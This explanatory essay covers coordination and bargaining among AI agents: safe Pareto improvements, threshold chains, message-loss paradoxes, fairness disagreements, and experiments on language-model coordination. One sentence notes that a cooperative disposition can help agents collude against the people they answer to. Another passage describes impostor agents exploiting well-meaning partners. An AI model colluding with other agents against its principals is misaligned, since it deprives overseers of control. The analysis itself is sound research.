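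Letting the agents read each other's code does not remove the danger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Suppose each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives up its side's favourite slot only against a program that always picks the opposing side's favourite. The best reply is a program that always picks one's own favourite slot. If both sides reason this way, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and there is no meeting.

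### Making a clash less harmful

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that are certain to leave no player worse off, even if nobody can predict how the bargaining would have gone. In their main example, two countries both want a desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. If both send an army to claim it, they go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The countries could tell their commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then bargain as they would have otherwise, but a clash no longer means war and is worth 1 to each country instead of −3.

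The same idea applies to the two firms, where "demand" means publishing the 40 percent program and "concede" means always isolating. The table shows the payoffs to A's and B's firms.

| | B demands | B concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands | 1, 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |
| A concedes | 1.2, 4.2 | 3, 3 |

The firms could agree that their agents will bargain exactly as before, but that if both demand, both will isolate anyway. A clash then gives each firm 3 instead of 1, and nothing else in the table changes. The agents must still bargain as though a clash were worth 1, because if they valued it at 3, demanding would be the better choice whatever the other did. Each firm must also make its instruction conditional on the other firm giving the same one. Otherwise, B's firm could tell its agent to demand every time.

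The firms may fail to agree that both agents will always isolate, even though such a deal might seem simpler. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain why in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If each firm expects the other to concede, each expects 4.2 and will reject a deal worth 3. A firm that expects less may still claim to expect 4.2 to get better terms. The safe improvement doesn't require the firms to agree about what would have happened otherwise.

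It does assume that the agents never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard both assumptions as very weak. The assumptions seem reasonable for agents that reason only from payoffs, but a language model might well bargain differently once its instructions mention that the threatened outage will never happen.

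Firms that form their own expectations also need a reason to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues write programs that first compute what their ordinary versions would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they keep the ordinary result. A player loses nothing by using such a program, provided it is certain that nobody will treat the program worse than its ordinary version.

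The players still have to choose among improvements, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several acceptable outcomes, and the list can depend on the other program's list. Under similar assumptions, each player is then willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the table above, the guarantee raises the result of a clash from 1 to 1.2, which is a small gain when 3 was available, but it matters much more when a clash means war.

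The assumption about punishment is the weakest part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, lists several doubts about it in its April 2026 research agenda. Another agent might bargain harder with anyone known to accept improvements, without examining the details. The published program also offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which the Center concedes "invites exploitation". The results assume that the agents commit at the same time and can check how each would have responded to other commitments, which most verification can't establish. Moral hazard is also a problem, because if clashes become less harmful, a firm may instruct its agent to demand more, and that agent will then have more real clashes with partners outside the arrangement.

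Some of these requirements may be avoidable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rest on promises, such as not using a certain weapon, that the other side can see being broken by watching the game. That would suit firms that can see each other's traffic but not each other's code. Their 2026 work adds payments between the players. In one version of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, the drivers agree that if neither gives way, a lottery will decide whether they crash or both swerve. They also agree on payments for the other outcomes. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so when neither gives way, each driver gets −2 on average instead of −9.

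All these improvements are safe only for the players. In the table, the records still leak in 60 percent of incidents when A concedes, because the customers take no part in the bargaining. More generally, a disposition to cooperate with other agents can equally help agents cooperate against the people they answer to.

### What a shared moral aim changes

So far each firm has counted only its own costs. Suppose instead A gives the payoff of B's firm a weight of w, where 0 means A ignores it and 1 means A values it as much as its own firm's payoff. If B isolates, isolating is worth 3 + 3w to A and waiting is worth 5, so A isolates if w is above 2/3. If B waits, isolating is worth 5w to A and waiting is worth 1 + w, so A isolates if w is above 1/4.

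Where a lone contribution does some good, the most conscientious agent is the easiest to exploit. An agent with a weight above 2/3 has no motive to free-ride. One with a weight of 0.5 free-rides if its partner contributes, but contributes if its partner refuses. B's firm can exploit such an agent by announcing that B will never isolate. Even an agent with a weight of 1 will isolate for a partner that never does, leaving its own firm with 0 and B's with 5.

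Macintosh discusses a more guarded kind of moral preference, suggested by the economist Amartya Sen. An agent with this preference most wants both parties to cooperate, but would rather defect than cooperate alone. A partner it knows to be selfish cannot exploit it. The agent needs assurance that its partner shares its preference, and an impostor will try to provide that assurance.

The first network game, where both firms care about the overall result, has the same weakness. A genuine partner would not want to trick A into isolating alone, because that yields 0 and waiting together yields 6. But an intruder who wanted both the outage and the records could do it by passing for a well-meaning partner. A should isolate whenever the chance that its partner will too is above 0.375. If 60 percent of the agents that claim to share the aim are impostors, isolating is still worth 4 on average and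 waiting 3.6, so A should isolate. In six incidents out of ten, it will then take down its firm's services without stopping the leak.

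## How willing agents can still fail to coordinate

Suppose there are no impostors, and every agent would contribute if enough of the others did. The group can still fail, because a mutual condition also allows everyone to wait. It can also fail because the firms may give their agents conditions that are each sensible but don't work together.

### A chain with one link missing

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. If ten agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the agent with threshold 0 acts first, then the agent with threshold 1, and each action triggers the next until all ten have acted. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first agent still acts, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two others to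 act first.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. All ten agents are still willing to contribute if the other nine do, so the two groups would behave the same in a test that gave each agent nine partners who contribute. Someone who saw only the outcome would probably conclude that the second group was selfish.

One fix is to make one of the agents with threshold 2 a second default first mover. It acts regardless of what the others do, so the count reaches two and the rest follow. However, two agents instead of one may now contribute for nothing. Even in the original chain, one offline agent stops everyone after it.

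Reischmann's conditional messages avoid the problem in another way. The computer looks for the largest group whose conditions all hold, which in both cases is all ten agents. A chain reaction instead starts with no agents and stops at the first group whose conditions hold, which in the second case is a single agent. But Reischmann's method requires the agents to trust the computer and let it bind them.

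Letting agents see more of each other's acts is a less reliable fix, because it helps only if it spreads contributing rather than free-riding. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small language model play six games and varied how many of the others each could observe. In a stag hunt that needed all ten to cooperate, the agents succeeded at almost any level of visibility. In a public goods game, the group did best when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the last round, because free-riding spread when they could observe each other.

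### One more acknowledgement

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that when agents are unsure of each other, repeatedly exchanging messages to become sure can fail completely.

The problem arises only when the payoffs differ from those in the first network game. Suppose an agent that waits can protect its own firm's records, which is worth 6 to that firm whatever the other agent does. If both agents isolate, each firm gets 10, but if only one does, its firm gets 0. Isolating is then worthwhile only if the other agent isolates with a probability above 0.6.

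Suppose also that only A can tell a real leak from a false alarm, and that one alarm in ten is real. Isolating during a false alarm is a pure loss. When a leak is real, A's system automatically notifies B, B's system acknowledges the notice, A's system acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

1. If the alarm is false, A waits.
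2. If B has received nothing, the alarm is false with a probability of 99.9 percent, so B waits.
3. Suppose A has sent its notice and heard nothing back. Either the notice did not arrive (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply did not (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that B has the notice is therefore just under one half. Since B waits without it, B's chance of isolating is below 0.6, and A waits.
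4. Suppose B has replied and heard nothing more. The chance that its reply arrived is again just under one half, and A waits without a reply. So B waits too.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. On average the systems send 100 messages before one fails to arrive, and both agents still wait. Rubinstein argues that players with a long chain of "A knows that B knows that A knows" can be in a very different position from players with common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

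The argument works only if the threshold is above one half. In the first network game the threshold was 0.375, so A will isolate if there is an even chance that B has the notice, and step 3 fails. Agents fall into this trap when they have a safe alternative and a lot to lose by acting alone.

Deciding in advance which message will be the last fixes this problem. If B's system sends no replies, A knows that its notice has a 99 percent chance of arriving. Isolating is then worth 9.9 to A's firm, and B can safely isolate whenever a notice arrives. Sending three copies would cut the failure rate to one in a million if the copies fail independently, but A would isolate alone whenever all three failed. A proposal followed by an acceptance also works, but B must then isolate without waiting for confirmation that its acceptance arrived.

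### Any two of three

Reliable messages don't help if the agents have not settled on a plan. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the network, and any two of the three can stop the leak. A third isolation would only add an outage. There are three equally good plans, one for each pair of agents. If each agent isolates independently with probability q, the chance that exactly two do is 3q²(1 − q).

| Chance that each agent isolates | Too few | Exactly two | All three |
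| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 2/3 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| 9/10 | 3% | 24% | 73% |

No value of q makes exactly two agents isolate more than 44 percent of the time. A published plan that names A and B does so whenever both are working, but their firms bear every outage. A shared random source spreads the burden. For example, the agents could divide the incident number by three and use the remainder to choose which of them sits out. Each then isolates in two thirds of incidents, as often as under the best independent rule, but always with exactly one other agent. The firms must trust whoever assigns the incident numbers, since that party could pick numbers that spare its own agent.

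Either plan fails if a chosen agent is down. If each agent is down 5 percent of the time, a given pair is available in about 90 percent of incidents. Having the spare agent step in after a deadline raises this to 99.3 percent, but the records leak until the deadline, and the spare must be able to detect that a chosen agent has failed.

### What language models find natural

Language models might sometimes coordinate without a published plan because they have learned from much the same text. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in games where players do well by picking whatever stands out to everyone, and found that the models often matched or beat people.

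The results are worse when no option stands out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the best plan, since it guarantees 5 points.

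Many models signalled anyway. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognised that neither code was better, then chose "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought "light on" naturally meant a dog. Alphabetical order doesn't settle the choice, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from 75 percent, as if the copies must share a code. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6 to 11 percent of trials, while Claude Opus 5 went from never removing it at low reasoning effort to doing so in 74 percent of trials at high effort.

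Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same written principle, which told them to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself, its failure rate fell from 53 percent of games to zero. But in a ten-round version, where partners have time to establish a code, Grok averaged 50 points with the principle and 95.8 without it, because it gave up points for certainty in every round.

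Communication can replace an agreed code, but the amount needed depends on the problem. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent when each could send one word first. One word was enough because everyone already knew which outcome was best. When the agents also had to divide up roles, a single round of messages had almost no effect. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used a classic computer science problem in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each agent needs two forks to eat, so if they all grab the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

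| Condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs that ended in deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 86.7% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| No messages, but a rule about which fork to take first | 0% |

Gemini was the worst of the five models. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs without messages, which was not clearly different from choosing at random (13 percent). One round probably failed because all the agents speak at once, so they can discover a clash but cannot resolve it. Three rounds required four to five times as many model calls. The ordering rule required none and produced more meals, but someone has to write it before the agents meet. All five models date from 2025 and each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, so the contrast between one round and three matters more than the exact rates.

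Training agents for reward may not fix coordination failures. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90 percent of runs both before and after reinforcement learning. A run in which no agent ate could still earn a high reward.

### Conditions that do not match

Programs that read each other need a common standard too. A text matcher rejects a reworded copy of itself, and proof-searching programs can fail in a similar way when a search limit is too low. If B's firm installs DUPOC with a tiny limit to save time, B finds no proof that A will cooperate, so it waits. A has a generous limit, but it can't prove that B will cooperate, because B won't. A therefore waits as well, although both firms chose the same rule.

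Raising both limits does not always help. Suppose CUPOD meets the program that waits only if it can prove "if I contribute, my partner will wait". Both programs contribute by default, so both would contribute if their limits were very low. Critch and colleagues prove that with high limits both wait, for the same reason that two copies of CUPOD do.

Simulating programs can clash over what to do when they stop checking. Suppose A uses the program that contributes without checking one time in ten and otherwise simulates its partner and copies it. B's firm considers unchecked contributions reckless, so its program *waits* without checking one time in ten and otherwise copies. If a and b are their chances of contributing, then

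a = 0.1 + 0.9b and b = 0.9a,

which gives a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.47. Their real runs use separate random numbers, so both isolate in about a quarter of incidents, neither does in another quarter, and one isolates alone in the remaining half. In the first network game, this is worth about 4 on average. Two copies of A's program would get 10 and two copies of B's would get 6, so the mixture is worse than either.

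The firms can solve all these problems with a common protocol that specifies the program, the search limit and what happens when checking stops. But a flaw in the protocol then affects every agent at once, and updates become harder. If each agent accepts only the newest version, agents stop cooperating during every upgrade. Accepting the previous version for a week would avoid that, but agents would then be trusting a version that may contain a known fault.

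### Disagreement over fair shares

Agents can also agree that they should act but disagree about how to divide the burden. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that we can read as a choice between two plans for the network.

| Outcome | Value to A's firm | Value to B's firm | Principle that favours it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
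| Both follow plan 1 | 4 | 1 | Maximise the total |
| Both follow plan 2 | 2 | 2 | Maximise the smaller share |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | Maximise the product of the shares |
| Each follows a different plan | 0 | 0 | None |

The mismatch arises because each firm trained its agent on a reasonable principle without consulting the other. Neither firm gains from it, so it is not free-riding. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, separately trained agents did much worse together when their principles differed. In a more complex game, some agents treated a partner's different standard of fairness as defection and punished it.

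One proposed fix is to give an agent several acceptable principles and have it switch when it sees that its partner is following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists shared no principle. The drawback is that a partner that accepts only its own favourite principle will always get it.

The table shows how strong that temptation is. Suppose two flexible agents toss a coin, a flexible agent gives way to one that insists, and a share r of B's possible partners insist on plan 1. If B is flexible, its firm expects 1.5(1 − r) + r. If B insists on plan 2, its firm expects 2(1 − r), which is more when r is below 1/3. The same threshold applies to A. If a third of the agents on each side insist, both firms get nothing in one meeting out of nine.

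Later work has found such disagreements even where the parties did not differ over money. In Glass's tournament, Chivalry and Cooperation coalition punished each other because their rules for treating unconditional givers differed. Which rule survived depended mostly on how common each was at the start. Chivalry needed an initial share of about 10 percent plus 1.3 times its rival's, so a better argument for its principle would not have been enough. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed a more guarded form of flexibility, in which agents list the outcomes they would accept. In this game, their guarantee would be modest, worth at least 2 to A's firm and 1 to B's.

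### The price of caution

Many of these failures get worse when agents protect themselves against exploitation. Suppose each agent runs independent checks on its partner and isolates only if the partner passes all of them. A genuine partner passes each check 95 percent of the time, and an impostor that never isolates passes each check 30 percent of the time.

| Checks required | Impostor gets A to isolate | Genuine pair: both isolate | Genuine pair: only one isolates | Genuine pair: neither isolates |
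| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Five checks almost eliminate impostors and so prevent lone contributions with them, but one partner now isolates alone in more than a third of meetings between genuine partners. In the first network game, A does best with no checks if 90 percent of partners are genuine (an average of 9.0, compared with 8.6 for one check), and with two checks if only half are.

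Language models show similar effects. Hayler and colleagues also tested a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn. Their written principle improved Grok's average score from −150 to −16, because the bridge collapsed less often. But the share of failed games rose from 14 to 30 percent, as each agent waited for the other to step on first. They compare this to two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers but badly with another car that yields. In the fork problem, most models found the task easy when agents took turns, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60 percent of runs. It spent about 36 percent of its moves waiting, compared with 11 percent for Gemini.

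Preparing agents for bad partners can also backfire. Madmoun and Lahlou had models play short games that reward defection, then gave them written lessons from those games before a longer public goods game. These models earned 27 percent less than models with no preparation. Models that played the same short games but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned more than the unprepared ones, so the lessons seem to have caused the loss. Some suspicion was reasonable because players could free-ride in the public goods game, but the models acted on it where cooperation could have earned them more.

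The firms can make checking less harmful to genuine pairs by having the agents exchange verdicts and isolate only if both partners have passed. With five checks, both agents then wait in the cases where one would have isolated alone, and the average result for a genuine pair rises from 6.3 to 8.4. Exchanging verdicts does not stop an impostor, which will always report that A has passed, and it adds messages that may not arrive.

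The agents therefore need a fallback in case the checks are unfinished at the deadline. If the rule is to isolate anyway, an impostor can stall until 14:04. If the rule is to keep traffic flowing, stalling gains the impostor nothing, but two honest agents with a slow connection will let the records leak.
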